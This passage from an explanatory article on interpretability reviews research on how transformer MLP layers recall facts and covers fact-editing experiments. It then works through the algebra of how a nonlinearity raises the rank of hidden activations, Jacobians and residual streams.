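where e_t is the token's row of the output matrix, o_c is what component c added at the final position, and the sum runs over all heads and MLP layers. Chughtai and colleagues also divided each head's share according to the word in the prompt that it came from.

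Some heads get their information almost entirely from the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, whether or not they fit the prompt. For example, one of these heads raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads use only the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Some heads do both. The following invented numbers show how these heads could together complete "The Colosseum is in the country of".

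| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that use the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that use the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither kind of head separates Italy from both alternatives, but the total does.

The MLP layers at the final position behaved like the heads that use the relation. After "plays the sport of", they raised the scores of many sports by similar amounts for every athlete, without favouring the right one. This resembles the value vectors that promote a category of words, such as drinks. MLP layers thus seem to contribute to recall at two positions, but to need to store information about the particular person only at the subject's position.

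MLP layers could store facts and still have a small direct effect on the right answer, because an MLP layer at "Jordan" can affect the final position only through attention, and the method attributes that contribution to the attention head. The results also come from a small dataset that Chughtai and colleagues wrote by hand.

They suggest that this mechanism partly explains why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Enriching A and then extracting B works in only one direction. Recalling A from B needs separate entries, as in Miller and colleagues' memory network.

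Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, used an automated search to find all the components a model needs for a given kind of knowledge. They treated each attention head and each MLP layer as a node in a graph, and connected two nodes if one uses the other's output. They then removed the connections one at a time and restored only those whose removal lowered the log-probability of the answer by at least a set threshold, which left a smaller graph called a circuit.

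In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than 10 per cent of the model's connections retained over 70 per cent of its performance on the prompts used to find them. An answer counted as correct if it was among the top ten predicted tokens. Random circuits of the same size got no answers right. The discovered circuits included both attention heads and MLP layers. They were spread over many layers in the GPT-2 models and were more concentrated in TinyLlama, a small model with the Llama design.

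On prompts that the search had not used, the circuits averaged 47 per cent correct, compared with 44 per cent for the whole model. When the task was to name the country a landmark is in, the circuit scored 36 per cent and the whole model 16. Yao and colleagues suggest that the components outside the circuits had added noise. But a circuit that does better than the model can't exactly describe how the model works. For capital cities, neither the circuit nor the whole model got any of the new prompts right, so the experiment can't show whether that circuit works for capitals in general or only for those used to find it.

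All the models in these experiments are small by current standards, and most have the older, ungated MLP layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied similar interventions to several model families. Early MLP layers again had a key role in GPT-style models, but attention mattered more for recall than the MLP layers did in Qwen-based models. Qwen models have gated MLP layers, but they also differ from GPT-2 in other ways, so the cause is unclear. The earlier findings about MLP layers may not apply to every modern model.

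### Reading the lookup neuron by neuron

All of this treats an MLP layer as a single block. In *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain what happens inside the early MLP layers, one neuron at a time. The team chose a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B completes a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with baseball, basketball or American football, and used a dataset of about 1,500 athletes.

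The team first removed everything the task didn't need, which reduced the network to five MLP layers (2 to 6, counting from zero) for athletes with two-token names. The input is the sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname, because early attention has already copied the first name to the surname's position. The output is a linear readout with three values, one for each sport. This reduced model consists entirely of parts of the original network and gets 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes right.

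The sum of two name vectors is an awkward input for a lookup. For any linear function f of such sums,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If f is a score for "plays basketball" that is high for both real players, it must also be high for at least one of the mixed-up names. The layers therefore need their nonlinearity, as in the toy example.

The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons recall facts in parallel. Each neuron would respond to certain combinations of names and directly add all the facts the model has learned about those people. Several neurons would respond to each athlete's name, which allows for superposition. The team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed.

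Cutting the connections between the five layers damaged performance, especially the connections from layer 2, although the layers should not need one another's outputs if the neurons work in parallel. The same neurons also did not matter for every fact about one person, as they should have. When neurons were silenced one at a time, the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan were almost uncorrelated for nearly every pair of facts.

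For the third prediction, it measured how strongly each neuron responds to the combination of names beyond its response to each name alone:

E(both) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

Here E is the average activation. The quantity is zero for a linear neuron and positive for one that detects the combination. For the toy neuron it is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5, all from the neuron's own ReLU. For the neurons that most directly affected the answer in Pythia, the median share from their own nonlinearity was only about 23 per cent, and earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

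Under the second hypothesis, the first few layers scramble each name into a vector nearly orthogonal to every other name's, as a hash function does, and later layers look up the scrambled name. If the early layers only scramble, a linear classifier should not be able to read the sport from them. But the classifier's accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, so they already contained some information about the athletes. However, the MLP outputs had lost 60 to 70 per cent of the linear structure described above, as the hypothesis predicts. The team concluded that the hypothesis may be partly true, but couldn't find a test that would confirm it or rule it out.

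It did find one neuron with a recognisable role, a neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players. In about 89 per cent of random pairs of a baseball player and an athlete from another sport, it was more active for the baseball player. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on ordinary text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". Even within the task it represents a category, since it doesn't distinguish one baseball player from another.

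The task itself may be part of the difficulty. An athlete's name gives almost no clue to the sport, so the layers can't learn a general rule and have to memorise each entry separately. Training does not favour arranging these entries in a way that people can follow. The data were also limited. Pythia 2.8B has about 10,000 neurons in each MLP layer, so there were only 1,500 facts for working out what about 50,000 neurons do across the five layers.

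The failure is evidence against the claim that each neuron pairs a readable key with a readable value, but not against the claim that MLP layers store facts. The reduced model has no attention after the names have been combined, so its five MLP layers must perform nearly all of the lookup from name to sport, which is some of the clearest evidence that MLP layers store facts.

More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for work on neurons. It reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and it uses neurons to trace circuits. Sparsity means that only a few units matter for a given computation, but it doesn't guarantee that one can read a stored fact from any of them, which the DeepMind team had hoped to do.

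### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be the best place to edit the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

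For each fact, they used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, such as Sweden in place of Spain as the location of a university in Madrid. They repeated the edit at nine different layers. ROME makes a rank-one change to the down-projection of a single layer. The measure of success is the rewrite score,

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it. Hase and colleagues compared this with the share of the total effect that tracing had recovered at the same layer for the same fact.

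If the assumption were right, edits would work best where tracing found the largest effect. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the rewrite score, while the tracing result explained 1.6 per cent. Adding the tracing result to the choice of layer raised the share explained by only 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8 per cent.

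These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so the layer number may predict success mainly because edits to the last layer do worse. These high scores also leave little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion doesn't depend on ROME alone. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Much of the variation was therefore left for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

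A likely explanation is that an edit in one layer can add enough of the new answer to the residual stream to outweigh what the other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to use some of them. But they also note that later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so layers should not be interchangeable.

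The result removes one argument for the hypothesis. Meng and colleagues supported their tracing results by successfully editing facts in a middle MLP layer. Since edits also work in layers where tracing finds little effect, a successful edit is not evidence that the edited weights held the original fact. The same objection applies to other studies that confirm a location by changing the model there.

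Tracing can still show where hidden states carry information that leads to the right answer. The finding about the subject's last token also has some practical support, because ROME works better on average at that token than at others. But tracing can't show that a fact is in only one layer, or which layer to edit.

### The same fact in different tasks

The accounts so far assume that a model stores one association between France and Paris and uses it for every question on the subject. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this assumption in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* and found evidence against it.

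They first tested OLMo 3 7B at 105 training checkpoints on 230 facts covering five relations, including capitals, official languages and the instruments musicians play. Each fact appeared in six tasks: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from four options, choosing a wrong answer, and judging whether a statement is true.

Suppose the model can first complete "The capital of France is" at checkpoint 20, and first becomes competent at multiple-choice questions at checkpoint 50. If both tasks use the same stored fact, it should be able to pick Paris from four options by checkpoint 50. In general, if T(f, t) is the checkpoint at which the model first retrieves fact f in task t, a shared store predicts

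T(f, t) ≤ max(T(f, any other task), T(t))

where T(t) is the checkpoint at which the model becomes competent at task t. Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as retrieved when the probability of the right answer, adjusted for chance, averaged more than 0.6 over ten wordings. They counted the model as competent at a task when it could retrieve at least a quarter of the facts.

The prediction failed for 47.9 per cent of 1,031 combinations of fact and task. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the figures were 50.9 and 49.2 per cent. In a separate test, the difficulty of the fact and the difficulty of the task were not enough to predict the model's performance. In the final model, 23 per cent of the variation depended on the particular combination of fact and task.

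The second experiment looked for the parts of the network responsible, in OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 2 9B. For each fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask that selects a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads. Training rewarded masks that met three conditions:

- Removing the selected components makes the model fail on that fact in that task.
- Removing them has little effect on other facts in the same task, or on the same fact in other tasks.
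- Copying their activations from a normal run restores the answer when meaningless tokens replace the subject in the prompt.

They found such sets in all three models and for all five relations, but the separation was not complete. Tasks in which the model chooses between given answers shared more components with other tasks than did tasks in which it produces the answer itself. Facts the model learned by producing answers also tended to become available in other tasks, whereas the reverse was less common.

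The sets also helped explain why models recall more when they write out their reasoning before answering. When the researchers removed the components for the task at hand, written reasoning largely restored the lost performance. But removing the components for *other* tasks hurt reasoned answers more than direct ones. The model apparently reaches the fact by a different route when it reasons first.

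These results suggest that a model can recall the same fact from different parts of the network depending on how the question is worded. Editing or deleting a fact in one format may therefore leave it available in another, and testing the edit with a single kind of question would miss this.

It is less certain whether the model stores the fact several times. The masks can select heads and neurons anywhere in the network, including those that carry the answer to the final position. Suppose the early MLP layers add "Paris" at the word "France" once, for every task, and each task then uses different heads to extract it. Those heads could satisfy all three conditions even though the MLP layers store the fact only once. The training results allow a similar explanation, because a model may have the fact and still fail to use it in a particular task. For example, picking Paris is harder when the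 other options include Lyon than when they are Oslo, Cairo and Lima, and this difficulty varies between facts. Limiting the masks to MLP neurons at the subject's position would help show whether the model stores the fact several times or stores it once and reads it in several ways.

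## How can projecting up and then down raise the rank of the computation?

Interventions on trained models show that MLP layers take part in recalling facts, but they don't show how much a layer of a given size can do. In the smallest Llama 3 model, each MLP layer maps 4,096 coordinates up to 14,336 and back down to 4,096. Without a nonlinearity between them, the two matrices can't produce a map of rank higher than 4,096, despite the wider space in the middle. The nonlinearity can raise only some of the quantities that people call the layer's rank.

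### Two matrices without a nonlinearity

Without the nonlinearity, the layer computes

y = W_down W_up x

The product W_down W_up is a d × d matrix, so its rank is at most d, however large the hidden width m is. The up-projection maps all inputs into a subspace of the hidden space with at most d dimensions, and the down-projection can't increase that number. If m is smaller than d, the rank is at most m.

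With Llama's dimensions, the two matrices have about 117 million weights. Their product has 16.8 million and computes the same function, so six-sevenths of the weights would be redundant. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an overview of transformers, makes the same point that an MLP layer without its activation function would be equivalent to a single linear layer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, includes a numerical check in which two linear layers and the single combined layer gave the same results on random data to within 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

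Adding a bias b to the hidden layer changes the output only by a constant vector, giving the affine function W_down W_up x + W_down b.

### Four quantities called rank

We have to look at many inputs together to see what the nonlinearity adds. Let X be a matrix whose N columns are different inputs. The hidden activations form an m × N matrix H = σ(W_up X), and the outputs form a d × N matrix Y = W_down H. "The rank of the layer" can refer to the rank of the weights, of H, of Y or of the layer's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input). The table gives the upper limit for each, assuming m > d.

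| Quantity | Upper limit on its rank | Limit for d = 4,096, m = 14,336 and 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, W_up or W_down | d | 4,096 |
| Hidden activations H over N inputs | the smaller of m and N | 14,336 |
| Outputs Y over N inputs | the smaller of d and N | 4,096 |
| Jacobian at one input | d | 4,096 |

The matrix W_up X has rank at most d, so only the hidden activations after the nonlinearity can have a higher rank. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weight matrices into simpler parts, describes the up-projection as receiving, apart from normalisation, linear combinations of what earlier parts of the network produced. The down-projection instead receives neuron activations, each of which may be a nonlinear function of everything the up-projection computed.

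The rank of H matters for memory because it determines which outputs the down-projection can produce. If H has rank N, its columns are independent, so whatever outputs we choose for the N inputs, some W_down will produce them. If the rank is lower, at least one input has hidden activations that are a weighted sum of the other inputs' activations. Its output is then the same weighted sum of their outputs, so we can't choose it independently.

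*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) distinguishes three ranks that are easy to confuse: those of the whole network's Jacobian, a single MLP layer's Jacobian, and the residual stream over a set of inputs. The same design change can affect each differently. In randomly initialised networks, adding each layer's output to the residual stream preserves the rank of the whole network's Jacobian. Using two matrices in each MLP layer preserves the rank of the residual stream, and the extra width between them preserves the rank of the single layer's Jacobian.

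### Three inputs on a line

A layer with d = 1 and m = 3 shows how the nonlinearity raises the rank of H. The inputs are 1, 2 and 3, so X is the single row (1, 2, 3) and has rank one. Each row of the up-projection is the number 1. The neurons use ReLU and have biases of 0, −1 and −2.

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Weight in the down-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
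| Bias −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| Bias −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Output | 5 | 0 | 7 | |

The activations form a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, so the matrix has full rank, here three, and the layer can produce any three outputs. Suppose we want 5, 0 and 7. Only the first neuron is active at input 1, so its weight must be 5. At input 2 it contributes 10, so the second neuron's weight must be −10 to cancel this. At input 3 the first two neurons contribute 15 − 20 = −5, so the third neuron's weight must be 12 to bring the total to 7.

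No linear map can do this, because it would have to give input 2 twice the output of input 1. An affine map can't either, since equal steps in its input produce equal steps in its output, whereas these targets go down by 5 and then up by 7. With the same weights and biases but no ReLU, the layer computes

5x − 10(x − 1) + 12(x − 2) = 7x − 14

which gives −7, 0 and 7. The ReLU changes only the first of these outputs. At input 1, the third neuron has a score of −1 and would subtract 12 from the output, but ReLU sets the score to zero.

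The output is still a single number for each input, so the matrix Y = (5, 0, 7) has rank one, like X. But this layer can produce any row of three numbers, whereas a linear layer can produce only multiples of (1, 2, 3).

The outputs can also have a higher rank than the inputs if the inputs don't already span all d dimensions. For example, suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and the inputs are (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0). If the same three neurons read the first coordinate and each writes its activation to a different coordinate, the outputs are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). The rank rises from one to three, which is the maximum for a residual stream with three coordinates.

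### More inputs, and layers without biases

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves the general version of this example. It shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can assign any n numbers to any n distinct inputs of width d. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a direction a such that the dot products a · x are different for all n inputs. This places the inputs at different points along a line.
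2. Give all n neurons the same key a, and choose their biases so that one neuron starts to respond just before each input on the line. The matrix of activations is then triangular, with no zeros on its diagonal.
3. Solve for the weights of the down-projection one at a time, as in the example above.

To produce d numbers per input, one can keep the same neurons and give each output coordinate its own row of the down-projection.

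All n rows of the up-projection W_up are equal in this construction, so W_up has rank one, but the matrix of hidden activations H has rank n. A low-rank up-projection therefore doesn't by itself limit the rank of H. The layer can treat more than d inputs independently even though W_up has rank at most d.

The construction is fragile, however. According to the same proof, the smallest eigenvalue of the activation matrix equals the smallest distance between an input and the threshold just before it. If 14,336 inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, this distance is less than 0.00007. A disturbance of that size could move an input to its neighbour's position and give it the neighbour's output. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them, and a real layer would need to spread its keys over many directions to tolerate noise.

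The example also depends on biases, which Llama's layers don't have. Without them, doubling a ReLU neuron's input doubles its activation, so the inputs 1, 2 and 3 would produce activations of rank one. A constant coordinate in the residual stream can replace the biases. Let the inputs be (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1), and let the keys be (1, 0), (1, −1) and (1, −2). The neurons then have the activations in the table, with rank three, although the inputs and the up-projection have rank two. The normalisation step before the layer leaves the rank of H unchanged, because dividing an input by a positive number divides the matching column of H by the same number.

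Other nonlinearities can have the same effect. *RankFormer* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forecasting time series, states a theorem for MLPs with any continuous activation function that isn't a polynomial, such as ReLU or Swish. For N distinct inputs, some weights give the outputs the highest possible rank, the smaller of N and the output width. Excluding polynomials matters for gated layers because the product of two linear functions is a polynomial.

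### Multiplication in a gated layer

Suppose we leave out the activation function of a gated layer, so that each neuron simply multiplies the outputs of the gate and the up-projection. If g and u are the neuron's rows in the two matrices and d = 2, the neuron computes

(g₁x₁ + g₂x₂)(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) = g₁u₁x₁² + (g₁u₂ + g₂u₁)x₁x₂ + g₂u₂x₂²

Whatever the neuron's weights, its activation is a weighted sum of the three quadratic features x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Three neurons could compute one feature each, and the hidden activations would then have rank three, compared with at most two for the inputs. A fourth neuron can't raise the rank further. For example, if it computes (x₁ + x₂)², its activation is x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², which is a weighted sum of the other three.

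With d coordinates there are d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products of two different coordinates, which makes

d + d(d − 1)/2 = d(d + 1)/2

features in total. The rank of H can't exceed this number, however many neurons the layer has. For d = 4,096 it is 8,390,656, or about 8.4 million. Llama's layers have only 14,336 neurons, nearly 600 times fewer, so m is the binding limit as long as there are at least m inputs. W_gate X and W_up X each have rank at most 4,096, but their element-by-element product can have rank 14,336.

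The limit on quadratic features does matter in a very narrow layer. With a constant coordinate added to the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the features are x², x and 1. These are just enough to produce the outputs 5, 0 and 7, through the function 6x² − 23x + 22. No other quadratic fits those outputs, so the output for a fourth input, 4, must be 26. The ReLU layer could give that input any output by using a fourth neuron with a bias of −3. Applying Swish to the gate removes the restriction, because the neuron then computes σ(g · x)(u · x), which is not a polynomial.

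### Rank at a single input

The Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes around one input. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. In an ungated layer, neuron i adds σ(k_i · x) v_i to the output. By the chain rule, the derivative of σ(k_i · x) with respect to x is σ′(k_i · x) k_i, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The Jacobian is therefore

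J = Σ σ′(k_i · x) v_i k_iᵀ = W_down diag(σ′) W_up

Here v_i k_iᵀ is the outer product of neuron i's value and key, and diag(σ′) is an m by m matrix with the m slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The slope of ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the sum contains one outer product for each active neuron. (The slope is undefined at exactly zero, which rarely matters.) Each outer product has rank at most one, so the rank of J is at most the number of active neurons, and it also can't exceed d.

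In the three-input layer, the first two neurons are active between inputs 1 and 2, so the slope there is 5 − 10 = −5. Between inputs 2 and 3, all three neurons are active, so the slope is 5 − 10 + 12 = 7. For the toy neuron that adds "basketball" for Michael Jordan, the Jacobian has rank one when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present. The Jacobian is zero when only one name is present, because a slight change to the input doesn't activate the neuron.

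Gated layers follow a similar rule. The derivative of σ(g · x)(u · x) with respect to x is

σ′(g · x)(u · x) g + σ(g · x) u

which is a single vector, so each neuron again contributes one outer product. With ReLU on the gate, neurons whose gate is closed contribute nothing. The difference is that the direction in which a gated neuron is sensitive depends on the input. In an ungated layer that direction is always the neuron's key.

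The bound means a layer can have a low rank at every input and a high rank over many inputs. Consider a layer with d = 2, four neurons and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each neuron has a different one of these vectors as its key and a bias of −0.5. At each input, the matching neuron has a score of 0.5 and the others have −0.5 or −1.5, so only the matching neuron is active. H is therefore a diagonal matrix of rank four, and the layer can give each input any output, whereas a linear layer would have to give (1, 0) and (−1, 0) opposite outputs. The up-projection still has rank two, the outputs have rank at most two, and the Jacobian at each input has rank at most one.

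An ideal lookup table would also behave this way. If each stored fact had its own neuron, and only that neuron responded to the fact's input, the Jacobian would have rank one at every stored fact, however many facts the layer held. A low-rank Jacobian is therefore not evidence that a layer stores little. A high-rank Jacobian doesn't show that it stores a lot either, because a purely linear layer can have a Jacobian of rank d at every input and still be unable to map three inputs on a line to arbitrary outputs.

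Sparse firing forces the Jacobian's rank below d only when fewer than d neurons are active. In Geva and colleagues' Wikipedia model, where d is 1,024, a layer usually had between about 410 and 2,048 active neurons. With 410 active neurons the rank is at most 410, and with 2,048 it is at most d. The actual rank can be lower, because active neurons with similar keys or values add fewer new directions. In a layer with random weights there are almost no such overlaps, and Everett shows that a wide ReLU layer, with about half its neurons active, reaches full rank when m is about 2d.

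A low-rank Jacobian J in the MLP layer also doesn't mean that the network loses information there. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the Jacobian of the full step is I + J, where I is the identity matrix, of rank d. A change to the input in a direction that J maps to zero therefore passes through unchanged. Taking the derivative with respect to the residual stream before normalisation lowers the rank of J by at most one, because normalisation removes changes that only rescale the residual stream.

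### Counting only the directions that matter

Exact rank is less useful for Swish and other smooth activation functions, whose slope is almost never exactly zero. Nearly every neuron can then add to the rank, however weakly it responds. Effective rank gives such weak directions less weight. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, defined it in two steps. First divide each singular value s_i by the sum of all of them, to get shares p_i that add up to one. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

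effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

For the singular values 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.216 + 0.347 ≈ 0.562, so the effective rank is exp(0.562) ≈ 1.75. If the two singular values were equal, it would be exactly 2.

Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change its effective rank. Their example is a 4 by 4 correlation matrix in which each row contains 1, ρ, ρ² and ρ in some order. When ρ is 0, both the rank and the effective rank are 4. When ρ is 0.9, the rank is still 4, but the effective rank is only about 1.5 because one singular value is much larger than the others.

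In the three-input example, the ReLU raises the rank by one but the effective rank by only 0.1. Before the ReLU, with the biases included, the rank is two and the effective rank is 1.73. After the ReLU, the activations have rank three, but their singular values are about 4.40, 0.72 and 0.32, so their effective rank is 1.83. The small singular values still matter, because without the third direction the layer could not produce the outputs 5, 0 and 7. But the down-projection needs large weights to use weak directions, and these weights also amplify noise in those directions.

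Other measures also discount weak directions, but they can give very different values for the same matrix. The table compares them for a matrix with singular values 3 and 1. The last three measures use the squared singular values, which make up 0.9 and 0.1 of their total.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero singular values | 2 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
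| The same formula with squared singular values | exponential of the entropy of 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²) | 1.22 |
| Stable rank | (3² + 1²) / 3² | 1.11 |

Numbers from different papers can't be compared without checking which measure each paper uses. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) notes that different versions of effective rank can grow at different rates as a layer gets wider.

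Real layers generally show the same rise in H as the constructed examples. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models and found that the participation ratio and entropy of the hidden activations were usually higher after the nonlinearity than before it. They calculated both from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which correspond to the squared singular values of the activations after subtracting the mean. The exception was the early layers of a model that used GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) without normalisation, where the nonlinearity hardly changed the entropy and most of the variation remained in a few directions.

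## How much rank do transformer MLP layers have in practice?

The algebra sets upper limits on rank, but a real layer's rank may be much lower. Researchers have studied this in networks with random weights, where they can often calculate the rank, and in trained networks, where they have to measure it.

### Attention makes positions more alike

The residual stream vectors in a text, one per position, form a matrix. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that a network made only of attention layers can drive this matrix towards rank one very quickly. Every position then has nearly the same vector, so an MLP layer would add nearly the same vector at "France" as at every other word.

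The collapse happens because attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of the others. Let r measure how far the vectors are from being identical. One attention layer reduces it to at most

c r³

where c depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. The cube comes from two effects. The softmax cancels whatever all positions have in common, so the attention weights at two positions differ only by about the square of r. The layer then uses these weights to average vectors that themselves differ by about r. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The proof guarantees a collapse only when the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues also saw it in experiments outside that range.

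Transformers avoid this mainly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there, so the original differences between positions can survive any number of layers. The proof shows only that transformers with some weights keep their rank, not that all transformers do.

MLP layers do less to counter the collapse. An MLP layer can slow it by enlarging small differences between positions, and the proof multiplies c by the largest factor by which the layer does this. But the layer processes each position separately, so it gives identical inputs identical outputs and can't restore a difference that attention has already removed.

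### Why the layer has a second matrix

MLP layers can also lose rank without attention. Everett measured the effective rank of stacks of MLP layers with random weights, usually with d = 256 and ReLU.

Suppose each layer had only one matrix and added ReLU(Wx) directly to the residual stream. ReLU outputs are never negative, so averaged over many inputs, each layer adds a positive amount to every coordinate. These averages all point partly in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), whatever the weights are. They build up from layer to layer until they dominate the residual stream, and all inputs end up with nearly the same representation.

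Everett calculated how closely the average outputs of any two layers align once this shared direction dominates. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

(mean of σ)² / (mean of σ²)

For ReLU and normally distributed scores with variance 1, the mean output is 1/√(2π) and the mean squared output is 1/2, so the similarity is 1/π, or about 0.318. The measured value was 0.320.

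The down-projection limits the build-up because each layer's W_down maps the direction (1, 1, …, 1) to a different random direction. The averages partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of layers, or about 10 times over 100 layers instead of 100 times. After 512 layers with one matrix each, a single direction carried practically all of the representation's squared magnitude, and the effective rank was about 1 per cent of d. With two matrices per layer, the strongest direction carried 70 per cent, and the effective rank was nearly half of d.

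This explanation may not apply to current models with gated layers. Everett found that the average output of SwiGLU layers also grows only with the square root of depth, and attributes this to the gate.

It is also unclear how much harm the collapse does. Everett trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With normalisation, their best accuracies were within one percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000 layers, even though the one-matrix representations started with an effective rank of about two. But CIFAR-10 is an easy task, and a language model has to distinguish far more than ten classes.

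### How wide the layer has to be

The hidden layer is made wider than the residual stream because the rank of a ReLU layer's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active neurons. With random weights, a neuron's score is as likely to be positive as negative, so about half of the neurons are active at any input. In general, let p be the share of the layer's m neurons that are active. The layer then has pm active neurons, each with a random key.

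Random keys almost always point in independent directions until there are d of them, after which they span the whole space. The random down-projection doesn't reduce their rank. The Jacobian therefore reaches full rank when pm = d, which gives the threshold

m/d = 1/p

For ReLU, p is 1/2, so the hidden layer must be twice as wide as the residual stream. The absolute-value function keeps every neuron active, so p is 1 and the hidden layer can be the same width as the residual stream.

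At the threshold, the active keys barely span the space, and some input directions have almost no effect on the neurons' scores. The ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the active keys measures this imbalance. For large layers it is

(1 + 1/√γ) / (1 − 1/√γ)

where γ = pm/d is the number of active neurons per dimension. The table applies this to a ReLU layer with d = 256.

| Hidden width m | Active neurons | Rank of the Jacobian | Largest singular value of the active keys divided by the smallest |
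|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 128 | about 128 | not applicable |
| 512 | about 256 | about 256 | no finite limit |
| 1,024 | about 512 | 256 | 5.8 |
| 2,048 | about 1,024 | 256 | 3.0 |

The original transformer's fourfold expansion is thus twice the threshold. But widening the layer still leaves the Jacobian's smallest singular values close to zero, because the down-projection has to map the surviving directions back into d dimensions, and a random matrix always shrinks some of them almost to nothing. Widening raises the Jacobian's effective rank to only about 80 per cent of d at the largest widths Everett considered.

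Smooth activation functions weaken directions instead of removing them, so Everett replaces p with the average squared slope. This gives approximate thresholds of 2.2 for GELU and 2.6 for Swish. The analysis doesn't cover gated layers like Llama's, so it doesn't show whether Llama's ratio of 3.5 is higher than necessary.

The calculation assumes that the up-projection and down-projection matrices are unrelated, which is true of random weights but might not be true after training. In a trained GPT-2 Medium, the average alignment between their directions was 0.96, where 1 is the value for unrelated matrices. The most aligned directions had a value near 5, but there were only twenty of them out of 1,024. These measurements support the assumption, but they don't show how many neurons remain active after training, which also affects the rank.

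### Initial rank and training

Everett also tested whether the rank of the whole network's Jacobian before training predicts which networks can learn CIFAR-10. The experiment varied the number of layers and the size of the initial weights, and compared two positions for normalisation. Most current models use Pre-Norm, which normalises the input to each layer but not the residual stream itself. The original transformer used Post-Norm, which normalises the residual stream after every addition.

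With Pre-Norm, the effective rank stayed above 20 per cent of d, and every combination of depth and weight size could be trained. With Post-Norm, deep networks with large initial weights lost almost all their rank. Accuracy fell towards the 10 per cent expected from guessing where the effective rank was 1 or 2 per cent of d. Smaller losses of rank reduced accuracy by several percentage points.

Pre-Norm and Post-Norm differ in how much each layer contributes relative to the residual stream. With Pre-Norm, the stream grows as layers add to it, while each layer's output stays about the same size. Later layers therefore change the stream relatively little, and the Jacobian stays closer to the identity. Post-Norm shrinks the stream back to a fixed size after every layer, so each new layer has as large an effect as the first, and rank keeps falling.

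This is evidence that rank at the start is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't establish that low rank causes the failures, because depth and large weights can disrupt training in other ways. The experiment also doesn't directly test widening, because all its MLP layers had m = d.

### How one layer can both lose and gain rank

Everett describes activation functions as reducing rank, referring to the rank of the Jacobian, which ReLU lowers by switching off neurons at a given input. ReLU raises the rank of H, from one to three in the three-input example, because different inputs switch off different neurons.

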